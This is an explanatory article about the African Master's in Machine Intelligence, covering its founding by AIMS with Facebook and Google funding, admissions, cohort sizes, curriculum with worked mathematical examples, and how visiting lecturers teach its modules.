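# The African Master's in Machine Intelligence: its curriculum and its teaching by visiting lecturers

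## Who is admitted, where they live and in what language they study

The African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) is a fully funded master's degree in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Students live on campus for the whole program, which lasts about ten months. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) launched it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2018, with money from Facebook and Google. Visiting researchers, many of them from company laboratories, teach most of the courses.

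AIMS is a network of postgraduate centres. The physicist Neil Turok founded the first in Cape Town in 2003. Others followed in Senegal in 2011, Ghana in 2012, Cameroon in 2013 and Rwanda in 2016 (AIMS South Africa, 2023). The statistician Jane Hutton describes the model in her slides: visiting academics teach, resident tutors support them, and the centres are residential and self-contained. Hutton (2026) also quotes a former head of Stellenbosch University, who remembered Turok's idea as "quite simple, very laudable and entirely unrealistic". AIMS now has more than 2,400 alumni. Its main degree is a one-year master's in mathematical sciences. Students take courses in three-week blocks, with lectures in the morning and problem-solving in the afternoon. AMMI kept this arrangement but teaches machine intelligence instead.

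### Founder, sponsors and launch date

AMMI's founder and director is Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Pierre and Marie Curie University in France. He began his career at Facebook's AI research laboratory and then moved to Google, where he set up and ran its AI centre in Accra, Ghana, from 2018 to 2022, according to allAfrica's *Moustapha Cissé dans le classement TIME des 100 personnalités les plus influentes* (2026). Facebook and Google were the degree's two sponsors, and he was working for Google when it opened.

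In *African Masters in Machine Intelligence* (2018), Facebook promised $4 million over several years and said researchers from its laboratories in New York, California, Montreal and Paris would help teach. Google's share is less clear. The launch announcement by AIMS (2018) names both companies as partners and quotes Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, but doesn't say how much either would give. AIMS Senegal's *Annual Report 2021* (2023) lists Google, Facebook and AIMS itself as the funders.

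Sources give two launch dates for AMMI. Its *About* page says September 2018, while AIMS Rwanda's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence* says 15 October 2018. The earlier date probably comes from AIMS's July announcement that the degree would begin in September, and it seems to have stayed in the programme's own texts after the start was delayed. The public launch came later. Pan African Visions (2018) published a release dated Kigali, 16 October, and a news report reprinted as AMMI's *Why Africa pioneer master's programme in machine intelligence came to Rwanda* says the launch was on a Monday, which fits the 15th, and that teaching would begin in October. Marc Deisenroth, a lecturer at Imperial College London who taught one of the first courses and had been in Kigali since August, also gives October in *Sabbatical Reflections*, which describes his four months there.

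### Getting in

Applicants need a bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering, or a recognised equivalent. According to AMMI's *Admissions* page, their average should usually be at least a B, or 80%. AMMI also asks applicants to show interest or background in artificial intelligence through courses and projects, to want to solve national or continental problems with science, and to agree to mentor a younger student.

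The file itself is short. Applicants upload a CV and their transcripts from every institution since secondary school, though they can apply with incomplete transcripts and supply the rest if AMMI preselects them. They write a personal statement of at most 500 words about their achievements and plans, and the page offers a 90-second video as an alternative. They name at least three referees. Under the rules in the 2020 version of AMMI's *Admissions* page, the office wrote to referees only after a first review, and only for the candidates it had retained, which spared a good many professors a letter. Neither version mentions an entrance test or an interview. (AIMS Senegal did interview most of the students for one of its other master's degrees in 2021.)

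Applying is free, and everyone admitted automatically receives a full scholarship.

A bachelor's degree is the minimum requirement, and some students arrive with well beyond that. Fadel Thior, from Senegal, was a year into a master's in computer science when an introductory course drew him to AI. He then started building a chatbot with two friends before AMMI accepted him into its first class. His classmate Aisha Alaagib had studied for a master's in mathematics and had no background in machine learning, as Ian Gormely reported for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre where both later interned. AIMS Senegal mentions graduates of its own master's programmes going on to AMMI, which is a second master's for them. Mathematics seems to have counted for more than prior exposure to AI, at least at the start, as Deisenroth found his students strong in mathematics.

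Gormely (2020), in *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students*, reports 31 places for more than 1,000 applicants in AMMI's first year, an acceptance rate of about 3% at most. AMMI's home page gives a rate of 6%, without a year. Both figures can be right. The second class of 77 students would be 6% of roughly 1,300 applicants, but AMMI doesn't say which intake or intakes its rate covers. For comparison, Facebook reported in 2018 that AIMS received around 6,000 applications a year for 250 places on its existing degrees, or about 4%. AMMI was therefore somewhat selective even by the standards of an already selective network. Free applications and scholarships also attract some applicants with little chance of admission, which lowers any such rate.

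### What the scholarship pays for, and life on campus

Jérémie Mabiala, who joined the 2024 class and later became a resident tutor, says his award covered tuition, accommodation and living expenses (Mabiala, in *African Masters in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Scholarship*). AIMS Senegal, which has hosted the degree since 2021, says its students receive a monthly stipend, housing and meals, but doesn't give the amount. It gave a fuller list in a 2024 job advert for someone to manage AMMI on site. The duties included students' flights, accommodation, local transport, health insurance and registration, as well as the catering contract. The manager would also book flights and rooms for the lecturers and keep the electricity, water and internet running.

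That list shows roughly what "fully funded" means in practice. If a university only waived its fees, the family of a student from Sudan or Kenya would still have to pay for the flight, housing and medical care.

The Senegal campus is in Mbour, a coastal city of about 200,000 people 80 km south of Dakar. AIMS Senegal's *Our Students* describes one residence for students and tutors and another for lecturers, both within walking distance of the classrooms. Students share double rooms and have a common living space and a laundry. The page covers the centre's mathematics students, so AMMI's arrangements may differ in some details.

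Lecturers live on site, so they also see students outside class. Marie Postel, a mathematician from Sorbonne University who has taught on the centre's mathematics degree, writes in the annual report that students, lecturers and staff continue their discussions over meals. She describes the rhythm of courses and projects as intensive, with seminars and sport as relief. Deisenroth describes the same arrangement in Rwanda, where students and lecturers stayed on campus and classes were small enough for direct and personal contact. He adds that lecturers have their travel, lodging and food paid for.

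### English in a French-speaking country

AMMI teaches only in English. This was unsurprising in Kigali and in Ghana, but Senegal's official language is French, and people in Mbour also speak Wolof, Sereer and Pulaar. AIMS Senegal, the centre that hosts AMMI, is otherwise bilingual. Lecturers on its other degrees may teach in French or English, slides help students who are weak in one of the two, and two language teachers work with students in the first months.

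Postel explains that she taught English classes at the centre because the students come from all over Africa. English also suits a degree that depends on visiting lecturers from laboratories in several countries.

Someone with a first degree from Dakar or Yaoundé may have done most of their mathematics in French and must then follow a fast course in English. In 2020 AMMI promised English classes to everyone it admitted. The later admissions page does not repeat this promise and says only that the programme is taught in English. It also does not say whether AMMI's students may use the two language teachers in Mbour. The 2020 rules required a certified English translation of any academic record in another language, but the later rules accept records in French without translation.

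None of this has kept French speakers out. Of the eighty-odd AMMI students AIMS Senegal had welcomed by the time of its report, the largest shares came from Sudan (21%), Senegal (16%), Cameroon (14.8%) and Nigeria (8.6%). About 38% came from Senegal, Cameroon, Congo and Benin, which are wholly or mainly French-speaking. The balance shifted further towards French-speaking countries in the 2024 class, for which Mabiala names nine countries of origin. In six of them (Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo, Benin and DR Congo), most universities teach in French.

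### Sites and cohort sizes

At the October 2018 launch, Cissé spoke of expanding to other African countries from the following year, according to the release published as ITEdgeNews' *AIMS launches novel masters in machine intelligence, a first in Africa*. Deisenroth gave a planned figure of 100 students in 2019. The second site opened on time; AIMS Ghana's *African Master's in Machine Learning* page dates its launch to 2019. Student numbers fell short of the plan, with AIMS counting 77 across Ghana and Rwanda when it invited applications for the third intake in *AIMS Launches Applications For Third Cohort*.

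In 2020 AMMI still told applicants that it would assign them to Rwanda or Ghana. The next class on record started in Senegal in January 2021. AIMS Senegal's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* page lists 39 students in that class and describes Rwanda and Ghana as previous hosts. Later cohorts stayed in Mbour, including the most recent, the 2025 cohort, whose preparatory classes Mabiala taught (Mabiala, in *Resident tutor fellowship at AIMS Senegal*).

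| Cohort | Site | Students | Countries | Women | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Kigali, Rwanda | 31 | 11 | 40% or 42% | ITEdgeNews; Deisenroth |
| 2019–20 | Ghana and Rwanda | 77 | 18 | 32% | *AIMS Launches Applications For Third Cohort* |
| From January 2021 | Senegal | 39 | not given | 33% | AIMS Senegal |
| 2021–22 | Senegal | 35 | not given | not given | AIMS Senegal |
| 2024 | Senegal | 15 | 9 | not given | Mabiala |
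| 2025 | Senegal | about 15 | 8 named, plus a few others | not given | Mabiala |

There are no figures for the period between 2021–22 and 2024. AIMS Senegal's total of more than 80 students exceeds the 74 in its two listed classes, so it must include students from outside those classes.

Even so, enrolment has clearly fallen. It peaked in the programme's second year at about three quarters of the forecast, halved when the programme moved to Senegal, and by 2024 was half the size of the first class. None of these sources gives a reason. Money is a plausible one, because AMMI pays for every student's flight, accommodation and meals, so its sponsors' budgets limit class size. The six cohorts in the table add up to about 212 students, just enough to fulfil Facebook's 2018 hope of giving an opportunity to "hundreds of African students in the coming years".

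The reported shares of women differ because of rounding and because they cover different groups. The 40% and the 42% both describe the first 31 students, of whom 13 (41.9%) were women; the launch release evidently rounded down. The 33% is the share in the first class in Senegal, which happens to be the same as the share among all AIMS alumni, a much larger group. AIMS Senegal gives a little over 39% for all its AMMI students.

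The 47% on AMMI's home page is undated. It is unlikely to be a running total and more likely describes a single year with a high share of women. The first two cohorts and AIMS Senegal's eighty-odd students together come to about 37% women, and two later classes of 15 could not raise that to 47% even if every student were a woman.

### Is AMMI still admitting students?

It is unclear whether AMMI admitted a cohort for 2026. In October 2026 its admissions page still showed applications as open, with a closing date of 30 November 2024, which fits the 2025 class. The previous call ran in October 2023 for a January 2024 start, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *AIMS Invites Applications for the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Program* (2023). On the same schedule, a 2026 class would have required a call in late 2025, but the page does not mention one.

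An out-of-date page is weak evidence that the programme has closed, though, and AMMI's website is out of date in other ways. It still presents Cissé as head of Google's Accra centre, but he left that post in 2022 and has since founded Kera Health Platforms, a health technology company. The August 2026 copy of AIMS Senegal's *Our Team* page lists both him and a programme manager for AMMI, which suggests that the programme is still running, or at least that nobody has formally closed it.

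Later that month, *TIME* magazine put Cissé on its list of the most influential people in AI. AIMS Senegal's *AIMS Network Celebrates Moustapha Cissé's Inclusion in the TIME100* (2026) praises the degree under the heading "The AMMI Legacy", but mentions neither current students nor a call for new ones, though it would have been a natural place to do so. The centre itself is open, since it advertised for teaching assistants in July 2026 (AIMS Senegal's *Call for Applications* (2026)). AIMS has also been recruiting for a different AI degree, a master's in AI for Science in South Africa, for which fundsforNGOs listed 40 Google DeepMind scholarships starting in September 2026.

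## What is taught and in what order

AMMI's year starts with programming and basic mathematics, then covers general machine learning, and then subjects such as language and vision. Neither AMMI's home page nor AIMS Senegal's page on the degree has a syllabus, so the details come from students and lecturers. The fullest account is *AMMI- 2019/2020 list of Courses*, an outline on a student's website. It lists the topics in a bootcamp, 15 courses and a final project.

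The outline has no dates, but it probably follows roughly the order of teaching. It opens with the bootcamp and closes with the project, and Covid appears as a topic under the fifteenth heading, about where a course taught in the spring or summer of 2020 would be.

### Bootcamp and mathematics

Some of AMMI's students presumably arrive knowing more mathematics than programming, and others the reverse. The bootcamp teaches all of them enough to build and run a model. In 2019/20 it had 12 topics, including data structures, linear regression, cloud services, and PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for building neural networks. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the output is close to the right answer. The bootcamp also included first sessions on images and language, so it was a small version of the whole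 degree.

In 2025 Mabiala's bootcamps covered Python, PyTorch, linear algebra and introductory machine learning. He doesn't mention TensorFlow or cloud services, though another tutor may have covered them.

The mathematics course had eight topics. Linear algebra deals with vectors and matrices, the lists and tables of numbers in which machine learning stores nearly all its data. Vector calculus describes how a result changes when many quantities change at once, and training a neural network depends on it. Probability quantifies a model's uncertainty. "Computing integrals" is useful later because Bayesian methods average a prediction over every plausible setting of a model, and that average is an integral.

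Two of the eight topics, linear regression and principal component analysis (PCA), were already machine learning. Linear regression fits a straight line or plane to data, and PCA reduces data with many measurements to the few directions in which they vary most. PCA is a good test of the earlier topics because those directions are eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, so a student needs statistics to write the matrix down and then matrix decomposition to find them.

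Deisenroth had built his course for the first cohort around the same two methods. He wanted to show students the mathematics often hidden in machine-learning algorithms, so that they would know why the algorithms work and what assumptions they rely on.

### From the chain rule to image recognition

The link between vector calculus and computer vision shows why the mathematics comes early. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two weights. It computes *h* = *w*₁*x* and then a prediction *p* = *w*₂*h*. If the right answer is *y*, the error is *L* = (*p* − *y*)². To improve *w*₁, one has to know how *L* changes when *w*₁ does. Since *w*₁ affects *L* only through *h* and *p*, the chain rule multiplies three rates of change:

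d*L*/d*w*₁ = d*L*/d*p* × d*p*/d*h* × d*h*/d*w*₁ = 2(*p* − *y*) × *w*₂ × *x*

Suppose *x* = 2, *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 3 and *y* = 2. The network predicts 3, so the error is 1, and the product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The product is positive, so *w*₁ should go down. Lowering *w*₁ by a hundredth of 12, to 0.38, brings the prediction to 2.28 and the error to about 0.08.

Backpropagation does this for every weight in a network. It starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, which saves a lot of computing because the formulas for different weights share many factors (2(*p* − *y*) is also in the formula for *w*₂). The deep learning course in 2019/20 covered backpropagation and then autograd, software that applies the chain rule automatically. PyTorch includes autograd, so students had probably been using it since the bootcamp without fully understanding what it did.

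A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the whole image, so it can detect the same edge or texture anywhere. A 3 by 3 grid has nine weights, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image would need 50,176. Training still uses backpropagation, but the rate of change for each weight is now a sum over all the grid's positions. The first computer vision course covered image classification, then these networks, then finding and outlining objects in a picture.

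### The five main subjects

Foundations of machine learning is the general course, on methods for classifying and predicting. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Natural language processing deals with human language, and computer vision with images and video. In the 2019/20 outline they had these topics:

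| Subject | Courses | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of machine learning | 1 | Logistic regression, linear classification, debugging and model search, data visualization, first sessions on vision, language and reinforcement learning |
| Deep learning | 1 | Multilayer perceptrons, backpropagation, autograd, convolutional networks, autoencoders, initialization, regularization, debugging |
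| Natural language processing | 3 | Word and sentence representation, structured prediction, language models, attention, transformers, machine translation, question answering, chatbots |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | Markov decision processes, exploration, dynamic programming, model-free prediction and control, value function approximation, policy gradients, classic games |
| Computer vision | 2 | Image classification, convolutional networks, object detection, segmentation, pose prediction, generative models, video |

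The topics within reinforcement learning build on one another. A Markov decision process describes a problem as states, actions and rewards, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. If the rules are known, dynamic programming can compute the value of each state, which is the immediate reward for the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Usually the rules are unknown, and model-free methods estimate those values from experience. When there are too many states to list, as in chess, a function has to approximate the values. That function is often a neural network, which is a good reason to teach deep learning first.

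Language took up the largest share of the curriculum, with three courses. The first covered ways of turning words and sentences into numbers. The second covered language models, which predict the next word, up to OpenAI's GPT-2. It also taught attention, which lets a network weigh all the other words in a text when it processes one of them, and transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention. The third course used pretrained models such as BERT for question answering and dialogue. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so this part of the curriculum was up to date.

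The outline contains a good deal of repetition. Convolutional networks come up in the foundations course, in deep learning and in both vision courses, while PCA appears in mathematics, in foundations and, in another form, in kernel methods. Some of this repetition may be accidental, since different people taught the courses, but it is still useful in such a fast-paced year.

### Specialist courses

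The other courses were narrower. Bayesian inference uses data to update a prior belief about a model's parameters, producing a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. Probabilistic graphical models represent the dependencies among many uncertain quantities as a network. Kernel methods compare data points using a similarity function, which lets linear models capture curved patterns.

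Tensor factorization breaks a large array of numbers into smaller pieces. The simplest case is a matrix, or table of numbers. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million entries, but if multiplying a 1,000 by 10 table by a 10 by 1,000 table comes close to reproducing it, only 20,000 numbers need to be stored. The course applied this to filling in missing parts of images, making recommendations and shrinking neural networks. The computational biology course applied AI to genomic sequences, cancer, farming and viruses.

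Optimization, the search for the parameter values that make an error as small as possible, is the twelfth heading in the outline, three after kernel methods. Its main topics that year were quadratic programming and duality, which students need in order to understand how the support vector machines in the kernel course work. If the outline follows the timetable, students learned about support vector machines before the optimization behind them. This may simply be because lecturers who have jobs elsewhere can't always come in the ideal order.

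By 2024 the optimization teaching focused more on training neural networks. Mabiala's account of his courses describes gradient methods and their faster variants, with theoretical exercises and code written from scratch. The courses covered stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction of improvement from a small sample of the data at each step. One lesson was that this method is efficient but does not reach the exact optimum without restrictive assumptions. Its estimates are noisy, so with a fixed step size it generally keeps moving around near the optimum.

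### Two lists for 2019/20

Gedeon Muhawenayo, also an AMMI student, published a 22-entry list for the same year. It includes speech recognition, geometric methods (which extend deep learning to data such as graphs and curved surfaces) and the social and ethical aspects of machine learning. The 17-heading outline has no heading for any of these three.

The degree ran in both Rwanda and Ghana that year, so each list may describe a different campus. Some evidence links Muhawenayo's list to Ghana. He comes from Kigali but took his degree in Accra, according to Arizona State University's *Emerging machine learning expert leads Kenya AI workshop*. But the author of the shorter outline doesn't name a campus, and AIMS Ghana's page on the degree has no course list to compare.

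The speech course doesn't show why the two students' lists differ either. Besacier, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, taught part of it online in June 2020, with recorded lectures that students at either site could have watched. His timetable is in GMT+2, which in June is the time in both Kigali and Grenoble. The lists could differ because the campuses taught different courses, because some courses were optional, or because the two students divided up and remembered the same year differently.

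Besacier's materials for the speech course show that he taught self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from recordings alone. He did so because speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text, usually needs many hours of transcribed recordings, and most African languages lack them. Each student also had to collect two hours of read speech in their own language, from a text of at least 20,000 words. This exercise suited the class well because its students came from 18 countries. Three people wrote a paper with him on speech recognition in African languages, in what he describes as an informal collaboration after the course.

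### What changed in later years

The foundations course was largely mathematics in 2018. In 2019/20 mathematics had its own course, and the foundations course became a practical survey. According to *Foundation of Machine Learning*, Cissé taught the course in two parts when Mabiala took it.

The first part was statistical learning theory, which studies when a program that does well on its examples will also do well on new ones. It starts with empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the examples from a set of possible models. If the set is too small, every model in it misses the pattern (underfitting), and if it is too large, the chosen model may have fitted the noise (overfitting). The bias-variance tradeoff describes the balance between these two failures. Cissé then covered regression, classification and three ways of reducing the number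 of dimensions in data.

The second part went from basic neural networks through convolutional and recurrent networks to attention and transformers. Transformers were therefore taught in an introductory course, whereas in 2019/20 they appeared only under language. The change makes sense because researchers now use transformers for images, sound and much else.

The 2019/20 outline has two computer vision courses, and Mabiala still reports two in 2025. The content has changed, and his earlier account includes diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. He also lists a course on machine learning operations, the work of keeping a model running once people use it. The closest equivalent in 2019/20 was the bootcamp's session on cloud services.

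It is less clear how much AMMI now teaches about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Mabiala lists natural language processing but no separate course on them. His language course may well have covered them, and the foundations course taught the architecture on which most of them run. Elsewhere in the network, AIMS South Africa's *Courses offered in 2025/6*, which covers a different AI master's, includes a three-week course on natural language processing and large language models. In *Teaching & Supervision*, Shamsuddeen Muhammad, one of its two lecturers, lists AIMS South Africa and AIMS Cameroon, but not AMMI, as places where he teaches it.

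### Theory and applications in ten months

In *My four-month sabbatical at AIMS Rwanda*, Deisenroth says the degree gives applied topics "an equal focus" with theory. The 2019/20 outline supports this quite well. He counts reinforcement learning, kernel methods, graphical models and optimization as theory, and deep learning, language and images as applications. If mathematics, Bayesian inference and tensors also count as theory, and computational biology as an application, there are seven courses of each kind, plus Foundations, which mixes both.

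AIMS usually teaches courses in three-week blocks, which according to Deisenroth have 10 hours of lectures a week plus tutorials and labs. Taught one after another in such blocks, the fifteen courses would take 45 weeks, which is more than the ten months available even without the bootcamp or the project. Some courses must therefore have been shorter or run side by side. Both happen in the AIMS network. Besacier's part of the speech teaching fitted into one week, and AIMS South Africa puts 19 courses into eight three-week periods, two or three at a time.

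Even a course with the full 30 hours of lectures moves quickly. Reinforcement learning covered ten topics in 2019/20, an average of three hours each. Many semester courses have about as many lecture hours, but their students have three or four months to do the exercises, get stuck and return to the material. AMMI's students have three weeks, possibly while taking another course.

The alternative, teaching half as many subjects for twice as long, would suit someone who already knew they wanted to work on, say, computer vision, but students new to the field can't know this yet. The theoretical half is also easier for AMMI's students than for most, because they are strong in mathematics. Mabiala came from pure mathematics, and the applied side required him to think about problems differently. He found that adjustment the interesting part, and it was what he had come for, so a degree in theory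 alone would have suited him less.

The curriculum's breadth seems right for a first degree in the field, as long as nobody expects it to produce specialists. Language, with three courses, was the only subject the 2019/20 class could study in much more depth.

### Ethics and safety

Only one of the 22 entries in Muhawenayo's list covers the social and ethical aspects of machine learning. The 17-heading outline has no heading or topic on ethics or AI safety. Mabiala doesn't name a course on either, though he gives only a selection. Lecturers may have discussed bias or privacy in other courses, and the entry's title doesn't show how many hours they spent on ethics.

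Such a small share was not unusual. A chapter in *AI Ethics in Higher Education* (2023), edited by Corrigan, Asakipaam and colleagues, notes that most African institutions with new AI courses had no AI ethics in their syllabi. In a survey reported in another chapter, 40% of responding staff at 12 universities in six African countries said that research methods courses included AI ethics. AMMI's 17-heading outline has no research methods course. AIMS South Africa, by contrast, gave Responsible AI its own three-week course in March and April 2026.

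## How a visiting lecturer teaches a module

Most of AMMI's lecturers have a full-time job elsewhere, so a module has to fit into the few weeks they can be away. A module starts with an agreement about its content. In 2018 Deisenroth heard that a machine-learning degree was about to open in Kigali and contacted Prince Osei, who ran the research centre at AIMS Rwanda that hosted the degree. Deisenroth recalls that they immediately agreed on an outline syllabus and the broad aims of the course. He seems to have decided the rest himself. Imperial released him from his normal teaching and administration, and the Royal Statistical Society supported the trip.

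Some centres give lecturers a more specific brief. Dunstan Matekenya, a data scientist, taught a big-data course on AIMS Rwanda's mathematics degree in 2021–22. He says in the World Bank's *Educating the next generation of African data scientists* that the academic directors wanted a very practical course because most of their others were theoretical.

AMMI then arranges the journey, including that of any assistants the lecturer brings, according to the 2024 job advert from AIMS Senegal.

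The usual three-week AIMS block has about 30 hours of lectures, plus labs. According to AMMI's launch announcement, as printed in Bizcommunity's *AIMS launches Africa's first masters in machine intelligence*, lecturers teach "in two three to six-week blocks". The wording is garbled, but it probably means that a block could last three to six weeks. In practice, some were shorter. Besacier's part of the speech course took a week, and Tondji (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning at AMMI*, describes his copy of the reinforcement learning materials as coming from "the RL week", though the slides run to at least a day 8.

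Two papers describe such blocks in other AIMS degrees. In *Teaching data science in Ghana*, Wood (2023) reports teaching 38 students for two hours a day over three weeks, with an assessment each week and an open-book exam at the end. In *Machine Learning Made Easy*, Edmonds (2023) describes a course at AIMS Cameroon planned as 20 hours of theory and 10 of practical work, with weekly assignments and short quizzes. These 30 hours include the labs, which Deisenroth counts separately.

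The lecturer sets the work and, in the AMMI modules with published rules, also grades it. After photographs with the class, the lecturer flies home.

### Resident tutors and lecturers' assistants

Resident tutors stay for the whole academic year. Deisenroth calls them one of the "teaching backbones" of AIMS because they know all the students and help each new lecturer settle in. They start before most lecturers arrive. At the two-week bootcamp in Ghana in October 2019, Ala Eddine Ayadi led the classes, while two tutors, Jerry and Kossi, ran tutorials and offered one-to-one sessions (Ajayi, 2019, *My First Boot Camp Experience*). The bootcamp ended with a six-day competition to predict wine prices, in which 35 students in 12 teams submitted 298 entries. Some teams trained models for more than six hours and took turns staying awake to watch them.

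AMMI in Ghana had only two tutors for about 35 students, or 17 to 18 students per tutor. AIMS Cameroon had eight tutors for 47 students in 2018, or about six students per tutor, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Diary entry of an RSS fellow teaching at AIMS Cameroon*. AMMI may have added tutors later in the year.

A lecturer's assistant comes for one module and knows its subject well, but has probably never met the students. Deisenroth's course had assistants of this kind as well as a tutor from AIMS Rwanda, Kossi Amouzouvi. AMMI's *Foundations of Machine Learning 2018/19* calls all four helpers tutors. Two of the others came from Imperial, and one of them, Pedro Martinez Mediano, also wrote the slides on information theory. The fourth was from Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Kigali.

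### A module in detail: kernel methods, 2019

Jean-Philippe Vert taught kernel methods to the first cohort in early 2019, with Yunlong Jiao as his assistant. Jiao's *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2019) identifies the class. The exercises, data and marking scheme are on a Mines ParisTech course page with the same title.

The first of the five practical sessions reviewed linear algebra and matrix calculus. Students then worked out on paper an algorithm for ridge logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and programmed it in the next session. After that they used support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, starting with straight boundaries and moving on to curved ones. The last session also covered the Nyström approximation, which reduces computing time by comparing each data point with a small sample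 of the others instead of all of them.

Students took two quizzes and worked on a real medical problem in teams of up to three. Vert gave them measurements of 4,654 genes in samples from 184 patients with early-stage breast cancer, some of whom had relapsed within five years of surgery. The teams had to predict relapse for 92 more samples.

A linear model gives each gene a weight and adds up the weighted measurements. Here the model has 4,654 weights and data from only 184 patients to determine them. Unless some patients' measurements duplicate others', infinitely many sets of weights will fit the training data perfectly. This would still be true if someone shuffled the relapse labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned anything about cancer.

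In an example with one patient and two genes, the measurements are 1 and 2 and the target value is 5. The weights (1, 2) give 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the weights (−95, 50) also give −95 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 5. If a small measurement error turns the 1 into 1.1, the first model predicts 5.1, but the second predicts −4.5.

Regularization penalizes large weights, which rules out solutions like the second. Ridge regression chooses the weights **w** that minimize

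‖**y** − X**w**‖² + λ‖**w**‖²

Here X has one row per patient and one column per gene, **y** holds the outcomes, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

**w** = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

where I is the identity matrix. Without λ the formula fails, because XᵀX is a 4,654 by 4,654 matrix built from only 184 patients and so has no inverse. Adding λI gives it one. In the example with two genes, λ = 1 gives weights of about (0.83, 1.67) and a prediction of 4.17. The fit is slightly worse, but the weights are small. To choose λ, one normally tries several values and checks each on patients left out of the fitting.

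The same solution can be written as **w** = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹**y**. The matrix to invert is now 184 by 184, with about 34,000 entries instead of 21.7 million, and each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar two patients are. A kernel method fits curved patterns by replacing that similarity measure with another, which takes little extra computation. Relapse is a yes-or-no outcome, so the students' own algorithm was for the logistic version, but it works by solving a series of weighted ridge regressions.

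Vert scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Each team gave every patient a score, with a higher score meaning that relapse seemed more likely. Turning the scores into yes-or-no predictions requires a cut-off above which patients are predicted to relapse. The ROC curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of relapsing patients correctly flagged against the share of other patients wrongly flagged. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who relapsed has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two patients who relapsed have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who did not relapse have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the relapsed patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

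Teams had to send their predictions by 1pm on Friday 1 February and give five-minute presentations that afternoon. Each quiz counted for 30% of the final mark, the presentation for 20% and the accuracy of the predictions for 20%. A student with 80 and 60 in the quizzes, 75 for the presentation and 70 for the predictions would get

0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 71

Raising the prediction mark from 70 to 90 would add only four points. Such a small gain seems sensible with 92 test patients, since one of two similar models can easily score higher by luck.

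### A team course: geometric deep learning

The geometric deep learning course was much larger. It covered how to build the symmetries of a problem into a neural network. For instance, the atoms in a molecule have no natural order, so a network that reads them as a list might give different answers for the same molecule if the atoms are listed in a different order. If the network adds up the atoms' contributions instead, the order doesn't affect the answer. The course followed a draft book by Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), which sorts such problems into five kinds of structure: grids, groups, graphs, geodesics and gauges.

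The book's four authors taught the course together. In 2021 they gave 12 lectures, three each, and colleagues helped with two tutorials and four seminars, according to Geometric Deep Learning's *GDL Course (2021)* (2021). Hogg's *Geometric Deep Learning (GDL)* dates the next edition to July 2022. It again had 12 lectures, but three tutorials and five seminars, including one on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Geometric Deep Learning's *GDL Course* lists 15 teachers for that edition, up from nine the year before.

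The team put recordings, slides and exercises online for anyone to use, and also reused them elsewhere. Bronstein (2021) says he adapted *Geometric Deep Learning*, a set of slides for a summer school, from the AMMI course.

The team probably taught the 2021 edition remotely. AIMS Senegal's *2020/2021 Academic Year* describes a mixture of online and classroom teaching that year, "with most of the courses delivered online". The students were on campus, according to one student's *Notes from AMMI 2020* (2021). The course's page doesn't say where the teachers were. There is even less evidence for 2022, though flying 15 people to Mbour for one module would have been expensive.

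### Teaching through the pandemic

In March 2020 the mathematician Marco Merkli was teaching at the AIMS centre in Cameroon. He left just before the borders closed, only because he had booked his flight a day early by mistake, according to Memorial University's *'Humbling' Experience*. After that, lecturers had to find ways of teaching from home.

For his week of online teaching in June 2020, Besacier recorded his lecture in seven parts and kept the live session for review and questions. On Monday, students spent three hours on their own learning to use a recording app, and on Tuesday and Wednesday he was online to help with their recordings. They had a reading group on Friday. Students submitted their speech data through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and he graded its quality and quantity. The practical work worked quite well online, partly because the students needed only a phone and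 their own language.

Some AIMS teaching stayed remote after the pandemic. Edmonds listed his 2023 classes in both Cameroon and Toronto time, and they began after 7 p.m. in Cameroon. At AMMI, lecturers were teaching in person again by 2025, when Mabiala posted photographs of two of them with the class.

### Who has taught

In the first two years, many lecturers came from the two sponsors. The table lists some of the people who have taught and, where known, their employers at the time.

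| Lecturer | Employer | Subject | Class or year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Deisenroth | Imperial College London | Foundations of machine learning | 2018–19 |
| Richard Zemel and Toniann Pitassi | Vector Institute | Social and ethical aspects | 2018–19 |
| Hugo Larochelle | Google | Advanced topics | 2018–19 |
| Mario Lucic | Google | Generative models and convolutional networks | 2018–19 |
| Antoine Bordes | Facebook | Language | 2018–19, 2019–20 |
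| Kyunghyun Cho | New York University; also Facebook until May 2020 | Language | 2019 to 2022 |
| Laurens van der Maaten | Facebook in 2019 | Computer vision | 2018–19, 2019–20, 2024, 2025 |
| Laurent Besacier | Université Grenoble Alpes | Speech | 2019–20 |
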